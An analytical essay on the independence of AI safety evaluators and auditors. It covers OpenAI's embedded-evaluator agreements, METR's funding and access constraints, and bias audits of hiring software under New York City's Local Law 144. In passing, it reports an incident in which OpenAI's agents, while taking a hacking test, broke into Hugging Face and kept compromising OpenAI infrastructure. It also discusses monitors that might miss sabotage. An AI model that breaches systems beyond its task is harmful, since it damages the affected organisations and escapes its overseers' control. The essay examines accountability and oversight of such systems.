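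Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four agreements includes a check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He calls this check the primary function of an embedded evaluator. The omission is surprising because OpenAI had asked for something close to it two months earlier. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document in which OpenAI invited outsiders to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. One of the questions for outsiders was whether staff had followed the conditions in the safety case.

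Apollo or Transluce may still come across a broken promise. But in a charter's terms, all four are evaluators rather than auditors, and OpenAI could receive four favourable reports without anyone having concluded that it kept its promises.

### Who pays the four evaluators

Transluce takes no fee for its pilot, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. METR takes no money from AI companies. Mother Jones reviewed all four agreements and mentioned no fee for Apollo or Goodfire. Either may have accepted one, since OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers compensation to everyone.

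OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. An evaluator that has discussed a sale with the company it studies knows how much that company's good opinion might be worth, although one could take Goodfire's refusal as evidence of independence. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked like contract work for OpenAI, and its main purpose supports his view. The public shouldn't count engineers who help to fix a model as a check on the company, even though their work is useful.

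OpenAI's protocols also mention disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", which usually means a delay before someone can move between an auditor and its client. Such a delay would address the problem of an evaluator hoping for a job at the company. How much it would help depends on how long it lasts and whether it also covers job offers.

### Did OpenAI keep its September promise?

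Critics said the agreements fell far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce wrote that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

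OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with outside evaluators over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads that work, said OpenAI was giving evaluators access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Both accounts can be accurate. The evaluators will see training data, unreleased models and the models' unedited written reasoning, which outsiders have seldom seen, but they still won't see everything an employee sees. The critics are right that OpenAI has so far not delivered what Altman promised.

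Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, also objected that OpenAI had dictated different terms to each evaluator. This complaint is weaker, because different evaluations need different access. Transluce doesn't need Slack messages to judge whether a test for deception is any good, and Goodfire needs parts of a model that Apollo might never look at. But an auditor would need those messages to find out whether managers ignored a warning before releasing a model. The missing access matters most for this kind of check, which none of the agreements includes.

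So far, Anthropic has promised the widest access to a firm that it pays and that sells Anthropic's products. OpenAI has given much less access to two nonprofits, Transluce and METR, which take no fee from it. Anthropic was also in talks with METR about an embedded evaluation that METR would fund itself, which could combine wide access with no fee.

### The list of approved staff

Employees can tell an evaluator where to look. As Von Arx put it, "They tell you what you're missing." They know which test somebody dropped because of a deadline and which safeguard they wouldn't trust.

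Apollo can speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI says the evaluators can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, which helps if they already know whom to ask for. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the team, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation, so an employee couldn't confide in the evaluators without OpenAI first knowing about the conversation.

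Apollo also can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

This rule is reasonable in that an employee may be misinformed or have a grudge, and a published rumour would be hard to correct. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a colleague switched off a monitor for a weekend. If the logs are outside the agreed scope, Apollo can't verify this itself, and OpenAI decides whether to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, a careful reader might learn that it had declined to attest to something about monitoring. That is better than nothing, but the reader still wouldn't know that the monitor was off.

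### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in October, a month before it announced the agreements. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* includes both sides' accounts.

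Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had done or put anything in writing. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had previously had access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

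OpenAI said the three people it fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told reporters that they had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo it released denied that the company fires people for raising concerns. The memo also "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had sent, including continued work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment on the firings.

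Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. People who work closely with evaluators handle a lot of sensitive information, so they have more chances to break a rule or annoy their managers.

The effect on other employees depends more on whether they know what is allowed than on who is right. If Korbak broke a clear rule and his colleagues know which one, they can follow it and keep talking to METR. If they know only that he lost his job over the way he spoke to METR, their safest course is to say very little. The three researchers warned that the firings were already having this effect.

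An example shows how fear and a restricted list can combine. Suppose ten employees know that somebody skipped a safety test, and each independently has a 20% chance of telling an evaluator who can speak to them.

| | All ten can speak to the evaluator | Only two can |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a 20% chance of mentioning it | 89% | 36% |
| Each has a 5% chance of mentioning it | 40% | 10% |

The figures are the chances that at least one person tells the evaluator. Restricting the list to two people lowers the chance from 89% to 36%, and fear then lowers it to 10%. The true chance in the bottom row could be even lower because real employees don't decide independently, since the same news frightens them all at once.

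The list might also have the opposite effect, because an employee on it has the company's explicit permission to speak to the evaluator, and Korbak's colleagues may now value that permission. OpenAI could get this benefit without the restriction by telling all staff in writing what they may discuss with evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

### What the evaluators may publish

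The November terms give evaluators more control over their reports than the terms OpenAI described in 2025. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can read it before publication and ask for redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but OpenAI can't request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both evaluators can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions.

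"Non-public information" covers almost everything an evaluator sees when it works inside the company. A ban on removing findings merely because they are unfavourable is also hard to enforce, because a damaging finding usually contains some technical detail that the company can sincerely object to. An evaluator could reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand on the categories of information it will leave out, such as source code or working jailbreaks.

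A redaction can change how readers judge a conclusion even when it leaves the conclusion's wording intact. Suppose Apollo concludes that OpenAI's monitors would probably miss some kinds of sabotage, and OpenAI removes the evidence. OpenAI can then describe the conclusion as one opinion among several, and outsiders can't check it. Removing the evidence weakens a favourable conclusion less, because the company won't dispute it.

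If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about a redaction or access, it goes first to its contact at the company. It can then take the matter to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or approach the committee directly. The committee, which has power over the company, will receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of the OpenAI organisation, and nobody outside that organisation decides the dispute.

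Transluce's most serious restriction is that it can't publish any results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one of them. Suppose it found that OpenAI's deception tests caught 95% of cases in a released model and 60% in an internal one. The public report could include only the first figure, which would be accurate but would leave most readers far too confident in the tests. Apollo's terms evidently allow more, since one of its two planned reports will cover internal deployment.

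OpenAI's September principles also give companies time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. Security researchers often work this way, because describing an unfixed flaw could help people exploit it. In an audit, however, the company may have fixed the flaw by the time the report appears, and can then present a breach as an improvement. The report should therefore give the date the evaluator found the problem and how long the company had been relying on the faulty safeguard.

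Accountants have firmer rules for gaps in the evidence. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant who can't get enough evidence on something important must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. The November agreements let evaluators explain what they couldn't see, and Transluce has promised to report every request for access that OpenAI turned down. That is good practice, but an evaluator can still describe a large gap in the middle of a report and put a reassuring sentence at the top.

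### Renewal as leverage

A company that hires an evaluator for a few weeks hardly needs a termination clause, because it can decline to renew the agreement. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI was due to start in early December 2026 and last six weeks. The two organisations intend to follow it early in 2027 with an assessment of about eight weeks that gives Transluce broader access, but they had not settled the details in November. Transluce will therefore probably be writing its first report while it waits for OpenAI to agree to the second assessment.

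Transluce earns no profit from OpenAI, but it exists to study AI models, so better access is very valuable to it, and a harsh report might put that access at risk. METR is in a similar position because it and OpenAI still had to agree on what its second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, would cover. A company could remove much of this pressure by signing the agreements for both assessments at the start, with the access for the second already fixed.

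More contracts should follow soon. Anthropic said in September that it would name more evaluators within weeks, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. The White House Accord's deadline for hiring an auditor is 31 December. A signatory in a hurry will find it quickest to copy existing terms, and those of OpenAI's pilots are among the few available.

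## Evaluators who take no fee but depend on access and donors

An evaluator can remove the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing the audited party's money. METR does this, but it has written that its need for good relations with AI companies affected how it produced its best-known report. METR is a good case for studying what dependence remains without a fee, partly because it has disclosed so much about its own position.

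### METR's rules on money

METR gets most of its income from donations, but it can't take any "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". A small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Its named funders include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also receives money from funds that pool many people's donations, such as Longview Philanthropy's.

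METR has grown quickly on these terms. CNBC (2026) reported that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and announced in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million in six months. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the new commitments come to more than $1.4 million per full-time employee.

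In the earlier model, an auditor wanted to please a client because it expected to profit from that client. METR expects no such profit, but the companies give it free computing that is worth a lot. During the Hugging Face investigation, its team used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in six days. At that rate, 200 days of work would cost about $13 million, nearly as much as METR's total contributions in 2024. METR now has $71 million in commitments, so it could pay for much of this computing itself whenever the model is on public sale, which would leave one less gift for critics to question.

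Donations can't buy an evaluator access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records, because the companies don't sell it. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. METR produced the other three without a company's involvement, and all three covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR could also test a released Claude model through an ordinary account, but it would learn little about what happens inside Anthropic.

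Evaluators also depend on continued access, much as paid auditors depend on repeat business. METR's *Updates* lists six pieces of work on Anthropic's models or safety measures between March and early November 2026, so a serious quarrel with Anthropic could end a large part of METR's work. It might also cost METR donations, since its *Progress Report* (2026), written for donors, presents "unprecedented access" as one of the year's achievements.

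### From approval to a week's notice

In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it had no formal arrangements or access commitments.

In 2025, OpenAI asked METR and others to review its safety testing of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it planned to let anyone download. A company can't recall such a model, so OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could train it further until it became dangerous. METR reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication.

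OpenAI also set the scope. It wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them.

METR wrote that OpenAI's approval process had not changed METR's conclusions, but OpenAI did ask it to remove one passage. METR had recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches the "High" danger threshold in its Preparedness Framework. The passage discussed OpenAI's response by comparing its published paper with an earlier draft that OpenAI considered confidential. METR could still report that OpenAI had not published the criteria, and that the company said it had internal thresholds but would not share them. Readers therefore got the criticism without some of the evidence for it, on a point that any auditor of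 the framework would need to settle.

The terms were better for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, its unedited reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which none of the companies had a right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

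METR did not get the same freedom in all its later work, since OpenAI still had to approve its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Leaving without a word

The companies in the pilot could also leave silently, for any reason, at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. METR prepared the private reports before that point, so a company could read what METR thought of it and then decide whether to stay.

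Suppose five companies join such an exercise and one of them has a serious problem. If that company has an even chance of leaving after it reads its private report, then half the time the public will read only about the four sound companies. All four companies named in METR's pilot stayed, and fewer might have joined without the option to leave. In a future round, METR could keep that option but announce at the start how many companies had joined, so that readers would notice if one was missing.

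The companies' second power was to remove or anonymise non-public information. METR marked a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it wrote that companies had removed several interesting supporting details that were left unmarked. Anonymity matters a great deal for a charter, though it may not matter much in a report on the whole industry, because a reader who learns that "one company" had a faulty safeguard can't tell whose promise to check.

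METR acknowledged that relying on strong working relationships had affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller judgement calls, such as how hard to resist redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. METR said it stood by its "claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations."

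An evaluator with no ties to the company would also leave out claims it couldn't defend. But if METR was stricter with criticism than with praise, the report would favour the company, however defensible each sentence was. An outsider could check for this only by comparing the private reports with the public one. METR's own assurance that it was even-handed is weaker evidence, since the advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment badly underestimated their own bias.

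The decision to avoid comparisons probably hurts readers more. A business choosing between Claude and Gemini wants to know which developer has the better safeguards, and METR was unusually well placed to judge.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

METR had less control over its investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. On 29 July 2026, the day the terms were agreed, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research were working on an outside assessment of how its models had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes those terms in detail. OpenAI paid METR nothing apart from the free credits.

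The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed the day before in a post on how outsiders should investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test that the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. That question is sensible, but the agreement excluded another that METR had proposed, about how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators could therefore trace the incident to a flawed test but not to flawed training, which would be more embarrassing for OpenAI.

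The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI ended the period under review on 13 July, although it had said publicly that agents continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after that date. An auditor checking OpenAI's charter would have needed to examine several of the excluded subjects, starting with the safeguards.

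OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from the company.

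Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew they might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and that this affected their judgement calls on drafting and redaction. Like METR in its earlier report, they stood by their conclusions. Their concern went beyond keeping OpenAI's goodwill. An investigator may go easy on one company so that the next one will also give access, and because this motive is public-spirited, it is easy to act on without noticing.

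A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for "demanding these extremely restrictive terms" and taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

But OpenAI also provided more evidence when the investigators pointed out gaps. According to Wijk and colleagues, they first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they noted the limits of this material in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied many more, bringing the total to about 1,300. A company that wants people to believe a report has a reason to fix a weakness that the report would otherwise have to mention. This gives an evaluator some bargaining power, at least over how much evidence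 it sees, though it didn't extend to the list of excluded subjects.

### What staff may say outside a report

An evaluator's staff learn much more than they publish. METR tells its employees not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, and asks them to avoid sweeping statements, such as saying that one company has nothing close to another's capabilities. The rule is reasonable, because a company would soon stop sharing secrets with an evaluator whose staff repeated them. But it also means that the public can learn what METR's staff see inside a company only through an official report, and the company may be able to have that information removed.

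METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an online comment that many researchers, "myself included", had felt unable to share criticisms of AI companies honestly beyond a few trusted people. She said the main causes included confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power, neither of which depends on a fee.

### Donors with shares and donors with opinions

David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's links with people and investors connected to Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. METR bans money from AI companies and their employees, which addresses the suspicion that Anthropic is paying for its own evaluations. But the published rule doesn't mention investors or former employees who may have kept their shares.

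The Substack writer Kevin Bass made a more detailed accusation in September, claiming that the Anthropic shares of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered the claim without verifying it. METR doesn't name either organisation among the funders on its website, but that list is incomplete, and a pooled fund can pass on money from donors METR doesn't name.

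Moskovitz answered that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him "no personal benefit". This is a good reply to a charge of greed, but the foundation can give more away if its shares are worth more, so the people who run it still have a reason to care about the price. Protos reported that Forbes put the holding at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic. A 0.8% stake would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. If a damning report cut Anthropic's value by 1%, a stake of that size would lose about $77 million, more than all the commitments METR raised in six months.

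A donor may also have a strong opinion about AI that conflicts with their financial stake. Moskovitz gave $10 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The institute's leaders argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone and that governments should stop companies from building it. Someone who cared only about the price of Anthropic's shares would be unlikely to fund that campaign.

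| A donor who... | would be pleased to read that... | and could bias a report towards... |
|---|---|---|
| owns part of the audited company | its safeguards work | a false pass |
| owns part of a competitor | the company broke its promises | an unfair adverse finding |
| thinks AI may cause a catastrophe | the danger is real and growing | adverse findings and high estimates of risk |
| thinks the danger is exaggerated | present safeguards are enough | a pass for every company |
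| sees the company as the most careful of a dangerous group | it behaves better than its rivals | leniency towards that company |

The last row shows why critics can accuse the same evaluator of alarmism and of favouring Anthropic. Somebody who is very worried about AI may also believe the world is safer if Anthropic stays ahead of its competitors. An evaluator with both opinions might overstate the general danger and still give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt on a particular promise. These errors wouldn't cancel out, because they affect different conclusions.

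Donors' interests also depend on the type of finding. An investor and a worried philanthropist might both welcome a report that a model is highly capable, the investor because a powerful product is worth more and the philanthropist because the report supports a warning. They would disagree about a report that the model's safeguards had failed. For an audit of a charter, a donor with a stake in the company is the more serious problem, because that donor gains from a false pass. An alarmist donor makes it easier for the company to dismiss a true adverse finding as propaganda.

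Donors seldom need to interfere with a report to have an effect, because they fund people whose judgement they trust, and people tend to trust those who agree with them. This selection favours one kind of conclusion even if every evaluator is honest, as it does when a company shops for a lenient auditor. An evaluator can protect itself by raising money from donors who disagree with one another and by securing multi-year grants that donors cannot withdraw after an unwelcome report.

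Readers also need to know how much each donor gives, because an organisation that gets 60% of its budget from one donor could close if it lost that donor. METR lists its funders without amounts. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, gives the month and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more in *Funders*. The list includes $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, so readers can see that Epoch AI relies heavily on that donor.

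METR could extend its ban on donations from company employees to anyone who owns shares in a frontier developer, but a complete ban would soon become impractical. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed to go public. Once ordinary investment funds hold its shares, almost every large foundation will own a few. A workable rule would need a threshold. For example, METR could ban donors who hold more than 1% of their assets in the audited company and require disclosure of smaller holdings.

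### Friends and former colleagues

Some criticism of METR concerns friendship and family. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose head, Paul Christiano, once shared a house with Dario Amodei and worked with him at OpenAI. Amodei's sister Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and now works at Anthropic. *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), published by The Blaze, a partisan conservative outlet, treats these connections as proof that METR isn't independent.

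These ties are weak evidence of bias in a particular report. METR separated from Christiano's centre in 2023, and a former housemate of Christiano's has little influence over how a METR researcher grades a test. METR's shared offices and some evaluators' close relationships with AI company staff, both of which METR disclosed, are closer ties and matter more.

A close tie can bias an evaluator against the company as well as for it. An evaluator whose partner sells Claude to businesses has a reason to be lenient, but one whose best friend works on a company's safety team may hear complaints about the management and want to help the friend win an argument. A disclosure is therefore more useful if it states where the friend or partner works and what kind of job they do.

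METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. NPR quotes METR as balancing "required skills and potential bias", which means it may keep someone with a conflict on a project if nobody else can do the work.

How often that happens depends on the number of qualified people. Suppose a project needs three specialists, and each qualified person has an independent 30% chance of a close tie to the company. If METR has four such people, the chance that at least three are free of ties is only 65%. If it has ten, the chance is 99.8%. The real chances would be somewhat lower, because people who share a building tend to have the same friends, so their ties aren't independent. METR can still use its new money to reduce personal conflicts by hiring more specialists, as well as to reduce its need for free computing, provided it doesn't hire most of them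 from the companies it evaluates.

The small pool of evaluators also makes a second opinion less independent than it looks. Ryan Greenblatt took part in the Hugging Face investigation as Redwood's chief scientist and a contractor for METR, and METR lists him among its technical staff. If Redwood later reviewed METR's work on OpenAI, readers could reasonably ask whether he was involved.

When METR can't find a specialist without ties, it could let one who has them design and run the tests, and have someone else decide in advance what result would count as a failure. That person would need to understand the tests but wouldn't need the rare skill of building them, so METR would have far more people to choose from.

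## Audits of organisations that use AI systems bought from others

Most organisations that promise to use AI fairly did not build the AI. An employer that sorts job applications with software, for example, usually leases it from a vendor and may offer the vendor's audit as evidence that it keeps its own charter. Even a flawless audit of the software can't show this, because the vendor's auditor doesn't see the employer's decisions about how to use it. The employer decides which jobs to use the tool for, what data to give it, what score an applicant needs, whether a person reviews rejections and what happens to complaints.

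New Jersey's civil rights regulators make the same distinction. According to Mondaq's *New Jersey Takes The Lead On AI Accountability In The Workplace*, their January 2025 guidance treats deployment as a separate source of bias from design and training. An employer can discriminate with a sound tool by using it for decisions it wasn't designed for, or by using it on one group of applicants but not another. The employer may be liable even if another company developed the tool.

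### One hiring tool under a fairness charter

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that scores job applicants. The vendor's auditor examines the scores of 1,000 men and 1,000 women and finds that 52% of the men and 48% of the women score above the median. The women's rate is 0.92 times the men's, and the auditor reports a small difference.

An employer buys the tool and interviews only the top tenth of the same 2,000 applicants, 130 men and 70 women. That is 13% of the men and 7% of the women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.54. The auditor measured correctly and the vendor didn't change the tool, so the larger gap comes from the cut-off the employer chose.

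Suppose the employer has also published a fairness charter with six promises.

| Promise in the charter | What the vendor's audit can support | What the employer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The tool doesn't disadvantage women or any racial group | How groups' scores compare in the audited data | Whom it rejected at its own cut-off |
| We use the tool only for suitable jobs | Which jobs the vendor designed and tested it for | Which vacancies it used the tool for |
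| A person reviews every rejection | Nothing | Time spent on reviews and decisions changed |
| Disabled applicants can ask for another assessment | Whether the software allows exceptions | Requests received and its answers |
| We answer complaints within 30 days | Nothing | The complaint file, including complaints it dismissed |
| An independent auditor checks the tool every year | The date of the audit and the version audited | The version in use |

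The employer can easily meet the third promise with only a cursory review. If the tool rejects 4,000 applicants in a month and a recruiter spends 20 hours reviewing the rejections, each gets 18 seconds on average. An auditor of the employer could check how often the recruiter overturned a rejection, or add a few obviously strong applications to the rejected pile and count how many the recruiter reinstated.

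Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that neither the employer nor the auditor it hires typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of the tool. Such an auditor may depend on the employer for its fee and on the vendor for its evidence.

### Who counts as independent in New York

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It began enforcing the requirement, Local Law 144, in July 2023. Under the law, an employer can't use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

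The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined an independent auditor in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) as one "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". The definition excludes anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. It also excludes anyone who, at any point during the audit, has an employment relationship with the employer or vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

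The definition doesn't cover fees, so an employer or vendor can choose the auditor, pay it and hire it again the next year. The rules on employment and financial interests apply only during the audit, so the auditor could take a job with the vendor a week later.

Employers tend to keep their auditors. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, which came in 44 reports. They found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and almost all of these came from the same auditor as the year before. This could be because the auditors were lenient, but it could just as easily be because they did competent work. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool in any respect. It may have failed tools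 in unpublished audits, which the researchers could not count.

### The impact ratio and how it can mislead

The auditor's main task under the law is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the share of the group's applicants who got through, divided by the share in the most successful group.

In the rule's example, 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) got through. White applicants had the highest rate of any racial group, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7 = 0.84. US regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and it is unreliable for small groups. In the same example, seven of 17 Native American women got through, for a ratio of 0.79. If one more had got through,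 the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but has to justify the omission.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's guidance says the law doesn't "require any specific actions based on the results of a bias audit", as quoted in Mondaq's *New York City Releases New Guidance* (2023). An employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might break other laws.

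Calculating a ratio leaves an auditor much less room for favouritism than interpreting a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". But someone still has to choose the data, and the rule lets auditors pool records from many employers that use the same tool. Suppose 99,500 records come from employers where half the men and half the women pass. The other 500 come from an employer that passes 125 of its 250 men but only 50 of its 250 women, so the women's pass rate divided by the men's is 0.40. The pooled ratio is 0.997, and this employer may post it as its own audit. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data its posted audit contained.

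Missing data can matter even more. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. The city's example leaves out 250 people for this reason. If all of them were Black and none got through, the ratio of 0.84 would fall to 0.51, and if all of them got through, it would rise to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%.

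Auditors can also use test data when there are too few real records. Some audits included applicant scores from a random-number generator, which reveal nothing about the tool because they don't differ systematically between groups.

For tools that score applicants, the rule is to compare the share of each group that scores above the median, regardless of the employer's cut-off. The employer in the earlier example could therefore publish a ratio of 0.92 even though its choice of interviewees gave a ratio of 0.54. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules don't settle whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

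### The employer decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city defines this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore applies if an employer gives the tool's score a weight of 34% and the CV and a written test 33% each. If the employer moves one percentage point from the score to the CV, the law no longer applies, though most applicants will get the same result. The employer itself decides whether the law covers its tool, and Wright and colleagues found no formal way to challenge that decision.

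In a study in October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 95% had no posted audit, but an outsider can't tell whether a given employer doesn't use such a tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law didn't apply to them. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so retailers and restaurants may behave differently.

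The published audits were suspiciously favourable. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule, yet people in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken down a report with low ratios, though the employer may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

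The results in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection look less favourable, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. An audit can contain dozens of ratios, so many audits can have a bad result even if few of the results overall are bad. Still, the 53% figure shows that employers don't hide every unfavourable number.

An employer with bad results has a financial reason to hide them. Failing to post an audit can cost up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, if the city finds out. Posting one with a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and losing such a case could cost far more. New York State strengthened these claims in December 2025 by writing into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even without intent, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments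 on AI Use*. The change gives employers more reason to fix a biased tool, but also more reason to withhold the audit that reveals the bias.

The employer can avoid an adverse finding by deciding that the law doesn't apply or by keeping the report to itself, and an honest auditor can't do much to prevent either.

### What the state found when it checked the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law in its first two years and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. They also tested the city's telephone hotline, and 75% of their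 calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The comptroller's second look serves as a check on the regulator's work, although the 17 potential problems it found aren't proven breaches. Some of them concerned the auditors' independence. The comparison covered only companies that had posted something, so neither count includes employers that used a covered tool and posted nothing, which is the more serious breach.

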